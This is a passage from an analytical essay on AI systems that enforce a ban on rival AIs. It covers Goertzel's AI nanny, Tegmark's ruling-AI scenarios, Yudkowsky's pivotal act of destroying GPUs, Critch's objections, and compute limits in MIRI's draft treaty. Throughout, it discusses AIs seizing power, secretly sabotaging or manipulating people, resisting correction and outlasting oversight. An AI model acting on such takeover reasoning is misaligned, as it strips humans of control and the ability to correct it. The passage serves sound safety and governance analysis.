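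Goertzel responds to the fear that the nanny would become a selfish dictator by saying that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to replace them with greedier ones. This seems right, but the nanny could cling to power without changing its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs would generally seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, which the nanny would not face. But resources are useful even without competitors. A nanny with a mandate to abolish disease could do it sooner with more laboratories, and sooner still if nobody could interfere. Goertzel also concedes that his reply no longer works if somebody gets past the nanny's defences and builds an equal. By his own account,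 then, the nanny would be most likely to start grabbing power when a rival emerges, which is also when people might most need to correct it.

The most important objection to a ban is that the nanny might not recognise a rival smarter than itself in time. Goertzel compares the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison is incomplete because chimpanzees never build anything cleverer than their supervisor, whereas the people under the nanny would already have built the nanny, which is cleverer than they are. They also would not need to understand the next AI they built, because engineers can train an AI without knowing how it will work inside. The nanny could still prevent a rival by watching for the large stocks of compute and long training runs needed to create one, which would be more reliable than waiting to judge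 how clever the finished AI was.

### Whether a nanny is easier to build safely

Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection that a nanny shares most of the problems of a Friendly AI comes from the chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), according to GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum. The builders of a Friendly AI have to describe good goals precisely enough that the AI interprets them as intended. They have to find out what humanity as a whole values, even where people disagree or haven't thought about it. They also have to ensure that the goals survive while the AI rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent.

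The nanny's designers would still have to describe its goals precisely. It is unclear, for example, whether "involuntary death" covers a patient who refuses treatment while delirious, and the mandate to block threatening technologies is at least as vague. They would also face part of the problem of finding out what humanity values, because the nanny needs to predict what a strong majority would oppose if they knew about it, though it doesn't need a complete theory of a good future. GreaterWrong's list of the nanny's parts describes this as reluctance to act against "humanity's extrapolated desires", which is very close to what Yudkowsky wanted his own AI to work out.

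The nanny's advantage is in the last problem, keeping goals stable through self-modification, because its builders tell it not to change its intelligence rapidly. Goertzel thinks most of the difficulty is there. One critic had gone further than Muehlhauser and Salamon and told him that a nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving AI with stable goals. He found this wholly implausible, since keeping goals stable through radical self-modification raises deep philosophical and technical problems, while the nanny is "merely" a very large and difficult engineering project. His argument has some force against that critic but less against Muehlhauser and Salamon, who can grant that the nanny avoids one hard problem and still say that the others are enough to make it unsafe. An AI that controls the world's robots and has a slightly wrong idea of its goals is dangerous even if it never becomes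 more intelligent.

The way AI has developed since 2011 also favours Muehlhauser and Salamon. Goertzel thought that turning an advanced AI into a nanny would be fairly easy if engineers had built it around explicitly stated goals, as in OpenCog, which he was working on. He allowed that it might be much harder if the designers did not understand the AI well, as with one that closely copied the human brain. Today's leading AIs don't copy the brain, but they are closer to his hard case, because developers train them on huge amounts of data and their goals are not written anywhere that an engineer could check. By Goertzel's reasoning, people should now be less confident that a nanny would be the easier thing to build.

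### The gatekeeper, the protector god and the benevolent dictator

Three scenarios in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) vary the features of the nanny. In each, a superintelligence holds power over humans, who live on, and in at least two it explicitly prevents a rival.

| Ruler | What it forbids | Do people know? | Does it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI nanny | Any technology that would threaten its goals | Yes | Within 200 years, unless people renew it |
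| Gatekeeper | Creating another superintelligence | They may not notice its interference | Never |
| Protector god | Perhaps any technology that could expose it | Many doubt that it exists | No end is planned |
| Benevolent dictator | Rival superintelligences, weapons and harming others, with extra local rules | Yes | No end is planned |

The gatekeeper forbids the least. Tegmark imagines it first spreading ideas that praise human self-determination. If researchers tried to build a superintelligence anyway, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. People would have to create any prosperity themselves, and the gatekeeper would not even stop them from causing great suffering or going extinct. Tegmark suggests that it could guard an "egalitarian utopia", in which robots make goods for free from shared designs and everyone receives an income. Even this narrow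 ban might deprive people of a great deal that a superintelligence could have invented. If people need a superintelligence to settle other star systems, the gatekeeper might confine them to the solar system forever.

The gatekeeper's goal is simpler than the nanny's, which should make it easier to specify. However, the instruction to interfere as little as necessary requires some way to measure interference. Tegmark's example of discreet sabotage is erasing researchers' memories of their progress, which many people would consider a much worse intrusion than openly confiscating their drawings. The gatekeeper also has to keep its goal while improving itself without limit, a problem the nanny's builders hoped to avoid. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Tegmark writes that nobody yet knows how to build a self-improving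 AI guaranteed to keep human-friendly goals forever, or whether it is possible. He was discussing goals in general, so this applies to the gatekeeper too.

The protector god is a gatekeeper that also secretly looks after people. It might prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way that looked like luck, or give an inventor a useful idea in her sleep. Tegmark says it is similar to Goertzel's nanny apart from the hiding, although Goertzel's nanny is also supposed to leave. Hiding makes people poorer, because the AI can only pass on technology that humans could plausibly have invented and can understand. It also has to let some preventable suffering happen so that nobody becomes suspicious. It may even hold back human science so that its own technology stays too advanced to detect. People would then live under a broader ban than the gatekeeper's without knowing it.

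The benevolent dictator gives people the most and also controls them the most. It has cured disease and ended poverty, and it divides the Earth into sectors for different tastes, including learning, art and wild landscapes. People can move between them on hypersonic transport. Everyone has a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, sedate, punish or kill them, and the AI limits how many children they have. Some scientists resent the ban on building their own superintelligence. Those who want humans to have more say over their future keep quiet, because opposing the AI would be suicidal.

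In these scenarios, people's wealth depends more on what the AI supplies, and whether it can do so openly, than on how much it forbids. Tegmark invented the scenarios, so they are weak evidence about any real AI, but the reasoning is sound. An AI that hides cannot give people a machine they could not have built themselves, and an AI that only guards against rivals has no instruction to give them anything.

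### If nobody designed the AI for the job

An AI that seized power for its own purposes might enforce the same ban as the nanny, but it would probably share only two of the nanny's seven goals. It would protect its existing goals, because it would stop pursuing them if they were changed, and it would prevent technologies that threatened it. It would have no obvious reason to limit its own intelligence, give up control, provide for humans, respect what the majority wanted or listen to people who thought it was mistaken.

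Goertzel's reply to his critics about surveillance and his comparison with the chimpanzees apply just as well to an imposed ban. The worry about world government no longer applies, because the AI already rules. But his point that an AI has no reason to change its goals also implies that people living under an indifferent AI could not expect it to grow kinder.

Tegmark describes one way people could prosper without an AI that provides for them. In his "libertarian utopia", superintelligences own most of the world but respect private property, and some humans live in zones where they have banned human-level AI themselves. These people are richer than most people today. They keep their own land, run their own economy, and occasionally copy a useful invention from the machines. An AI that only wanted to prevent rivals could allow the same arrangement and enforce the ban itself, if it was willing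 to leave people enough land and energy. Tegmark doubts the arrangement would last, because the AIs need nothing from humans and he sees no clear reason for them to go on respecting human property. Kurzweil has speculated that AIs would respect humans for having given rise to them, but Tegmark replies that humans show no such gratitude to their own DNA, whose goals they frustrate whenever they use birth control. Even if the AIs did go on respecting human property, they could persuade people to sell it, for instance by offering to save a sick child's life in exchange for land.

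## Pivotal acts, and why destroying the chips once is not enough

Goertzel's nanny would have to watch the world for up to two centuries. It would be simpler if an AI could do one thing that left nobody able to build a dangerous AI, and then stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an action on this scale a pivotal act, and his stock example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train most large AIs.

### What counts as pivotal

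Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, according to *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment (making an AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend). The definition covers more than shutting down AI projects. For example, an AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at ten thousand times normal speed, giving them centuries to work on alignment while the rest of the world had only months or years.

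Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red ones good and black ones disastrous. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important, while a joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing changes a great deal, though not necessarily for the better. A permanent selective ban would be such a joker. Arbital lists preventing all hostile superintelligences as a possible pivotal act, but says that "in the nice case" the prevention is only temporary. It considers a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies a borderline case.

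Raemon, a forum writer, recalls in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that he only started hearing the term in 2020, and that it spread quickly after Yudkowsky's institute published a series of conversations in 2021. The term covered disasters too until 16 November 2021, when an editor of the Arbital entry, after checking with Yudkowsky, restricted it to good events, according to a note in the forum thread *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*. Under the narrower definition, an AI that seized power and destroyed the world's chips for its own safety would not be performing a pivotal act, even if it did exactly what a benevolent AI would do. Under Arbital's definition of existential catastrophe, an AI with the wrong values taking over the universe is one, and presumably would still be one if the AI let people live comfortably.

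### Why the example is so drastic

In *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people can't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as humans across most mental work. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading project could destroy the world, five others could too, and that later projects would need a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power to do it. The biggest developers could delay this by all holding back, but preventing it would require stopping both hardware and software progress everywhere. Building a harmless AI would not help, because somebody else could still build a harmful one. He concludes that whoever first has a powerful enough AI must use it to stop the others.

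He also argues that no weak, safe AI could do this. If the task were easy, people could already do it without an AI, but their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to stop. An AI that could overcome all those opponents could also kill everyone, so its designers would have to make it choose not to.

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as a measure of how powerful the AI would need to be. He writes that he doesn't advocate it and calls it a mild overestimate of what is necessary. He imagines microscopic machines hunting for GPUs all over the Earth, and thinks making them safe in such a complicated environment would be needlessly difficult. *Pivotal act*, a page in Issa Rice's wiki, preserves an earlier wording in which self-replicating machines melt GPUs and do nothing else, and the hard part is making sure they do nothing else. He uses the example mainly to test other people's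 ideas about alignment, by asking whether those ideas would work on an AI strong enough to shut down every GPU in the world.

Yudkowsky admits that he also chose his example because he could disown it when people objected, since he thinks every real candidate for a pivotal act is too shocking to discuss in politics. He has told readers that he can see an easier act but has not described it, so nobody can check whether it would avoid the problems of the one he talks about.

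### From a single act to a standing ban

If an AI destroyed every GPU in the world, the factories would still be there, and the engineers would still know how to run them. A commenter who has worked on hardware projects estimated that a plant takes about 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished chips. So the first replacements could appear within half a year, though replacing the whole stock would take much longer.

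Sabotage through computer networks would achieve less. The same commenter cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Its makers designed it for a single, known target, and he estimated that it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. An attack on AI projects would have to work on many different systems at once, including machines with no internet connection, and it could not reach spare chips in a warehouse.

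The AI could also destroy the chip factories, which are far harder to replace than the chips. But people would still have their power grids, steelworks, universities and most of their engineers, so rebuilding might take a decade or two. After deindustrialization, survivors would have none of these advantages, and rebuilding might take several generations. In the thread about nuclear strikes on chip plants, one participant rated such strikes as only borderline pivotal.

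Governments would treat the destruction as an act of war or terrorism. One reader told Yudkowsky that unless a major government backed the team responsible, the nearest authorities would arrest its members, confiscate the AI and use it for other things. Yudkowsky replied that a team whose machines could find and melt GPUs could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. This answers the objection, but it requires the team to have enough military power to hold off every state. He conceded that he didn't see how anyone would get into this position in the current world. The least implausible case he could offer was an emergency pact between Singapore and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The reader doubted that a small country could hold on to such an AI when every large one would want to seize it.

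In that exchange Yudkowsky also said that melting the existing chips would not be enough, because it would cause only a short and expensive delay. The act would count as pivotal if the machines also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". Elsewhere he set the limit at clusters of four GPUs, and said the task included surviving the reaction of governments and interest groups.

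This addition turns the single act into a ban that something has to enforce every day. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, points out that the definition of a pivotal act doesn't require anyone to take over the world. If eating ten bananas in a minute would stop a misaligned AI from ever being deployed, that would count. In practice, though, someone has to keep the world in a state where no such AI can arise, and Mayer sees no way to do this without a lot of control.

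People would also adapt. One commenter suggested that chip designers would study how the machines distinguished forbidden GPUs from permitted processors, then design an AI chip that looked permitted. The same commenter noted that ordinary processors can do much of the same work, and another pointed to projects that spread a computation over many separate computers. Someone replied that an AI able to destroy the GPUs once could also take any further steps needed. It probably could, but each step would be an act of policing, and the policing would have no obvious end.

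A longer exchange in the comments under *AGI ruin* was about whether an AI that could do all this would be any easier to make safe than a permanent guardian. One reader thought not. If people could build it, he said, they could almost as easily build an AI "security service" that protected the world from misaligned AI and otherwise left people alone. His opponent thought the narrow task was far easier. The team could have its AI design a few machines, retreat to a Moon base with ten years of supplies, and melt the GPUs from there, all with an AI that knew almost nothing about human beings. The reader answered that the AI would have to understand people to cope with commandos or missiles. (He also stressed that this was a thought experiment and that neither of them was seriously proposing it.)

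The narrow AI seems easier to build if the ban only has to last a few years. Over a century, engineers would keep finding new ways around the ban, and the AI would have to understand what they were trying to do, which would take most of the abilities of Goertzel's nanny.

### Who would hold the unlock

An unlock would be a decision to let people build advanced AI again, and Yudkowsky's phrase leaves open who would make it. The team whose AI destroyed the chips is the obvious candidate. Its members could keep the ban until somebody worked out how to build a safe superintelligence. In a comment on *AGI ruin*, a defender of the idea said that humanity could take twenty or even a hundred years to argue about what to do next.

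In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares responds to the worry that a pivotal act would give a few people too much control. He agrees that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but since none exists, he thinks the job falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He wants those people to stabilise the world without locking in their own values or anyone else's, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago.

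This is good advice, but nothing would force the team to follow it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) quotes Friederich's warning that people with a near-monopoly on AGI aligned with their goals might have far more power than any technology gives anyone today. The team would give up some of that power by lifting the ban. It could also nearly always find a respectable reason to wait another year, because it could never be quite certain that a new superintelligence was safe. An international body might be harder for one faction to capture, but Soares expects design by committee to go badly.

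It is also possible that nobody would be able to lift the ban. One reader noted that if the police jailed the team after the launch, its machines might go on destroying GPUs indefinitely, leaving people under a permanent ban that nobody had chosen. The designers could build in a timer, but then everyone who wanted to build a rival would know when to be ready.

A human team that imposed the ban would be persuaded to lift it once somebody learned how to make a superintelligence that reliably served people. If an AI imposed the ban for its own safety, it would control whether the ban was lifted, and the same discovery would give it more reason to keep the ban, because such a superintelligence might be its most dangerous rival.

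### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, objects to AI developers even intending to do this. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagines a company that plans to use its AI to shut down all other projects by force, perhaps by hacking them, destroying their hardware with tiny robots or threatening them. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions would avoid working with it, and its staff would trust each other less as it grew. Once it had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves. Former employees would spread word of the plan, and other companies would fear an attack and race to build powerful AI first.

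Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he argues that the leading company still doesn't have to stop them itself. It could show its early systems to neutral and influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. He also wants humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, as long as AI developers aren't the ones planning to build them.

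One commenter pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. He argued that governments had not banned it, even though everyone understands why plagues are frightening and there is no giant economic incentive to do the research. He expected them to do no better with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits much larger. He thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by orders of magnitude, even after allowing for the hostility it would provoke. Critch replied that the commenter was still judging the act apart from the intentions that must come before it. Neither could offer much evidence, but later events slightly supported Critch. About a year later, one of Critch's critics wrote that his own prediction deserved less credit because governments had moved marginally closer to stopping AI work, though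 he still expected no ban.

Another commenter suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company in order to perform a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning group that found itself able to perform one should go ahead. Well-meaning groups would then have no need to race, since each would be content for another to do it. This only works if the groups trust each other's motives and competence, and Critch argues that plans of this kind destroy that trust.

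In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch describes how many institutions might reach a similar result together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if many states and companies each built a part. He thinks the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once.

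Yudkowsky asked who would run the global dictatorship that operated the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, and who would control its weapons. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. Another commenter asked what would happen if an emitter in the United States detected a rogue AI in China. These questions are reasonable, but most of them also apply to burning all GPUs, Yudkowsky's own example. Both proposals end in lasting enforcement, and the main advantage of Critch's is that more of the people living under it would have agreed to it.

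Recent proposals rely more on consent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that states agree on restrictions, with no AI to impose them. One reason it gives is that misaligned AIs might exterminate people to stop them from building powerful competitors. A ruling AI might want its own ban for the same reason, to prevent competitors. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's researchers think people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it forever.

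Critch's objections concern what happens before anyone has decisive power. They are reasons to doubt that a small group could impose a benevolent ban without first provoking a disaster. They wouldn't apply to an AI that already ruled the world, because it would have no competing companies to alarm.

### Changing minds instead of destroying hardware

Several commenters thought the example drew too much attention to GPUs, which matter only because people want to use them to build AI. In the discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a critic of the whole concept complained that it encourages people to look for heroic actions, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. Another reader thought it would be very hard to make a swarm of machines destroy some computers and spare others. He found it easier to imagine a social consensus, or a religion, whose followers destroyed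 anything made "in the image of a mind".

A comment in *Pivotal acts might not be what you think they are* describes how such a consensus might arise. A misaligned AI tries to take over the world and narrowly fails, killing tens of thousands to millions of people. The major powers then ban AI development and use military force against any government that breaks the ban. The commenter calls deliberately causing this an incredibly dumb idea, but argues that an act can be pivotal if it durably changes enough people's minds.

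Much of the argument depends on the word "durably". People who remembered the disaster might gladly enforce the ban, but their great-grandchildren might see no reason for it. A ruling AI could maintain the taboo better, because it could shape what people read and learn for as long as it ruled. Tegmark's gatekeeper starts this way. If people didn't want a rival AI, the ruling AI would seldom have to take anything from them by force. But it would still have to watch for the few who disagreed, and many people would consider lasting manipulation worse than losing their chips.

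### What people would get in return

The AI nanny and the pivotal act both aim to stop people from building a dangerous AI, but they would affect people's lives very differently.

| | Destroying the chips once | Also preventing new clusters | AI nanny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until factories replace the chips | Until somebody lifts the ban | Up to 200 years, unless people renew it |
| Scope | GPUs that already exist | Networks of GPUs, and whatever people invent to replace them | Any technology that threatens the nanny's goals |
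| Consent | None | None, and the enforcer must be able to resist governments | The nanny avoids what it predicts a strong majority would oppose |
| What people receive | A little time | Much more time | An end to disease, involuntary death and scarcity, if it works |

A pivotal act alone would not create abundance, since people would keep the economy they had, minus the chips. Literally burning all GPUs would do a lot of damage, because most phones and laptops have a graphics processor built into their main chip. Forbidding only networks of GPUs would be much milder. A student could still play games on her own computer, though her university would lose the machine it used for training AIs and probably for much of its climate modelling. One commenter thought a powerful AI would be an easy trade if its only harm to most humans was burning their GPUs.

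An AI that could build microscopic machines could presumably make medicines and houses too, but asking it to would be riskier because it could misunderstand each additional task. The defender of the Moon-base plan expected that the first AIs people managed to align would only just be able to perform a few tasks safely, and that even six months of extra work might turn success into failure. Goertzel gave his nanny all these tasks from the start, which makes its rule much more attractive but also makes the design much more dangerous.

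A ruling AI with purposes of its own would not have this difficulty. It could already make the goods, so people would go without only if it preferred to use its resources for something else. It might also let people make their own. In a discussion of *AGI ruin*, one commenter imagined an AI that blocked only systems above a certain level of intelligence or risk, and left people free to develop weaker ones that could cure cancer, stop ageing and help them travel in space.

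## What would have to be forbidden

An AI that blocked only the riskiest systems would have to judge each system before anyone had built it. Researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) faced the same problem when they drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would have preferred to limit AIs by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it, so they limited what developers need to build one. A superintelligence could probably predict better, but withholding something a project needs would still be the more practical way to stop it in time.

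To build a rival AI, people need chips, chip factories, training methods, experts and data, and an existing model to start from helps. But much of the data is ordinary writing, which nobody could ban without removing books from libraries.

### Factories and chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that come only from the Dutch company ASML, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty. An enforcer could stop the supply by closing a few plants. But similar plants make processors for phones, laptops and hospital scanners, and no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process as advanced. Manufacturers reached that standard around 2011, so closing every plant that meets it would gradually take away most modern electronics. Under the draft, plants that make AI chips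 would have to shut unless inspectors could monitor them and track what they sold.

Closing the factories would also leave people with all the chips they already had. Engineers often count these in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, when it corrected an error of about a million and described it as roughly 5% of the total. By October, Epoch AI found, the capacity of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months, so an AI that took power a few years later would have far more chips to collect.

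The draft treaty would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without supervision, while larger clusters would go into monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns about that many. The treaty would cap any training run at 10²⁴ operations, which would take sixteen H100s two years at full speed and about four at a more realistic speed, so an illegal run on legal hardware would be very slow. However, the cap on further training of an existing model is only 10²³, which the same chips could pass in about ten weeks at full speed. Because the cluster would be unsupervised, inspectors would have to learn about such a run in some other way.

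MIRI's researchers would use sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers to look for hidden clusters. They want to find old chips as well as track new ones, even though the new ones will soon outnumber the old, because ten thousand hidden chips could train the same AI whether the rest of the world had a million or a billion.

Moving big clusters into monitored centres would disturb ordinary life much less than closing chip factories. Households would keep their computers, and a film studio or weather service could rent time in a centre. But a government that seized a centre could begin a forbidden run almost at once. If the chips and their supply chain were gone, the drafters estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They accept the shorter warning because they want people to keep using today's AI. A ruling AI might be able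 to accept the shorter warning too, because it could guard the centres with its own machines.

### Models that people have already copied

When a company publishes a model's weights, people copy them onto private disks, and nobody keeps a list of the copies. To enforce a ban on open weights, a ruling AI would have to search every disk or stop people's computers from running the models.

A copied model is valuable because somebody has already done the computing. According to the draft treaty, training two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit for new models, so anyone with a copy has a model that nobody could legally train again. This is presumably why the treaty limits further training of old models more strictly than the training of new ones.

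The best open models are probably months behind the best closed ones. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the gap between closed and open models is likely to be similar. If an AI seized power soon after people built it, millions of people might therefore be able to download a model only slightly weaker than it. After a few decades of improvement, the AI would have little to fear from those models directly.

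The models could still help people do research. The draft treaty warns that an AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware. Forbidding humans to do AI research would achieve much less if anyone could ask a model to do it.

The treaty doesn't restrict running existing models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so the clusters people could keep would run most of the models companies have published. Allowing this seems reasonable while none of these models is dangerous. If one were, the drafters say, governments would have to control running models too, using more invasive measures. People would then lose the translation, programming help and medical advice they could previously get from their own computers.

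### Methods and the people who know them

Nobody can confiscate a published method, so a ban on algorithms can only stop new ones. The draft treaty would restrict research into general-purpose training methods that greatly increase an AI's abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It would also cover more efficient AI chips, ways of making them, and ways of spreading training over scattered computers. AI for diagnosing disease, driving cars and automating factories would stay legal. MIRI cites the "born secret" rule of the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

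The Allies in occupied Germany could concentrate on the step from laboratory to factory, but AI research has no such step. A new training method may be a few pages of code, and someone with enough chips can use it the next day. An enforcer therefore has to intervene earlier, when the work still looks like mathematics. Most methods also have more than one use. A technique that trains a protein model with half the compute might do the same for a general-purpose AI. The ban would therefore slow some medical research even if the enforcer allowed medical AI, and it would also restrict freedom of inquiry.

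The draft treaty partly avoids the need to judge each idea by including a list of approved techniques. Anyone training a model with more than 10²² operations could use only those techniques, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. This is a clever rule because a secret discovery is of little use until someone applies it, but the rule fails if they can apply it on a computer that nobody inspects.

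MIRI's researchers think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this kind of work, and they would monitor them through interviews and protected whistleblowers. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work. A ruling AI could be more generous and pay every machine-learning researcher well to do something else. But a good programmer or physicist can learn the field in a few years. To keep the number of experts small, the AI would have to keep watching each new generation or stop universities from teaching the field, which would leave doctors and engineers without a tool they now use routinely.

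### Why a fixed ceiling fails

A limit on compute weakens as ideas improve, though it seems simpler than a limit on ideas. Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes C operations today, and that better methods divide this number by g every year. After t years it takes C/gᵗ, which eventually falls below any fixed limit. If C is 10²⁷, the limit is 10²⁴ and g is 3, this happens after a little over six years.

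Ordinary hardware becomes dangerous in the same way. A graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so 10²⁷ operations would keep about 320,000 cards busy for a year. One card is enough once C/gᵗ has fallen to 3 × 10²¹. This takes ln(C ÷ 3 × 10²¹) ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

- at g = 3, about 11.5 years
- at g = 6, about 7 years
- at g = 1.1, about 133 years

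The middle value of g, 3, has the best evidence. The draft treaty takes it from Ho et al. (2024), who studied past progress in AI algorithms. A value of 6 might describe a world in which AIs did much of the research, and 1.1 a world in which a ban had almost stopped that research, but nobody has measured either.

The card's speed is realistic, if a little low. MIRI puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer does roughly 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At g = 3, a card at the top of that range would bring the date forward by a year. Real training wastes perhaps half of a chip's speed, which would delay the date by more than half a year.

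The value of C is close to a guess. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4, and none took over the world, but nobody knows how much more computation that would take. An error in C matters most where a research ban is working well. A tenfold error moves the date by only two years at g = 3, but by 24 years at g = 1.1.

The extrapolation can't continue forever, because at g = 6 it implies that after twenty years one card could train a dangerous AI in three thousandths of a second. Training must take some minimum amount of computing, and C would stop falling there. The human brain offers a very rough guide to that minimum. If the brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common guess within a wide range, a person reaches thirty after about 10²⁴ operations. One card would need three centuries for that, but a few hundred cards could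 do it in a year. The true minimum could be much lower, since there is no evidence that evolution found the most efficient way to learn. It could also be higher, because a newborn brain already contains the results of evolution.

Some gains depend on scale. A method may save a lot of compute in a huge training run and almost none in a small one, so progress measured on the largest models is weak evidence of what one card could do. A single card also has too little memory to train a large model efficiently.

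Both of these make the 11.5-year figure too pessimistic for a single card, but progress can also come in jumps. Ho et al. estimated that the transformer, the design behind most large language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. A wholly different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start. And at g = 3, a group that hid ten thousand cards in one building would have enough compute after about three years, long before a minimum or a lack of memory was likely to stop them.

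### Less research or fewer computers

An enforcer can lower the limit as fast as methods improve. To keep the thousandfold margin in the example at g = 3, it would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations over ten years. One graphics card can do that many operations in two days, so the enforcer would have to control how people use their gaming computers at home. MIRI's researchers aren't sure that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong even if it were possible.

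The alternative is to lower g by banning research, so that people can keep more hardware. The table gives the number of cards that could train the example's dangerous AI in one year. The ruling AI would have to keep any group well below that number.

| g | Years until one card is enough | Cards needed after 10 years | Cards needed after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | Less than one | Less than one |
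| 3 | 11.5 | 5 or 6 | Less than one |
| 1.3 | 48 | About 23,000 | Less than one |
| 1.1 | 133 | About 120,000 | About 2,700 |

Over ten years, almost any serious research ban would let people keep powerful computers. Over fifty years, even a small leak of new ideas matters a great deal. If g is 1.1, a university could still own a few hundred cards, but if g is 1.3, even one card would be too many. An AI that means to rule for centuries would therefore have to stop research almost completely or eventually take away most computers, unless C reaches its minimum first.

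Each ban also makes the other more effective. Researchers test new methods on large computers, so taking those computers away should lower g by itself. Closing only the chip factories works less well. In the seven years a chip might last, the compute needed for a dangerous AI falls by a factor of about 2,000 at g = 3, so the surviving chips could become dangerous faster than they wore out.

A ban on hardware is easier to check than a ban on research, because inspectors can count chips. But a secret discovery would make the true value of C lower than the enforcer believed. Unlike human governments, a superintelligence could do the forbidden research itself, find out how little compute a dangerous AI could ever need, and set the hardware limit safely below that. People could then study AI freely, because no discovery would let them build a dangerous AI with the hardware they were allowed. Whether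 they could also keep their own computers would depend on how high that minimum was.

### Draft treaties

Human proposals differ in how much they rely on each ban. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Governments would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and put a ceiling on the compute in any training run, lowering it as algorithms improved. They would make no exceptions, even for armies, and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. Yudkowsky was tempted to exempt AIs trained only on biology, but would drop the exemption if it complicated matters. The plan restricts computers but not research, so g would stay high and the ceiling would have to fall quickly.

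*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes two compute limits. States would regulate developers above a "Danger Threshold" and forbid any AI above a higher "Moratorium Threshold". Both thresholds would have to be lowered as methods improved. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* relies more on the chips, which would report directly to an international agency how much computing they did. The agency could step in if better algorithms made it necessary.

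MIRI's draft treaty combines the bans most fully. Its limit of 10²⁴ operations is deliberately lower than what some existing models used, because MIRI expects methods to improve before any treaty takes effect. A technical body could change the limits, and in an emergency its director could change them immediately for up to thirty days. But since the treaty also restricts research, its limits should not need to fall as fast as Yudkowsky's. The technical body could also approve larger runs for medicine or self-driving cars, which Yudkowsky's plan would forbid.

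Much of MIRI's text deals with mistrust between the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries would have to give in-person approval for each run above 10²² operations, each country could veto the technical body's decisions, and a state could leave with a year's notice. Signatories could respond to a secret project with sanctions and, as a last resort, with targeted cyberattacks or military force. A single ruling AI would have no treaty partner to reassure, so it could omit all of this and use the technical parts almost unchanged.

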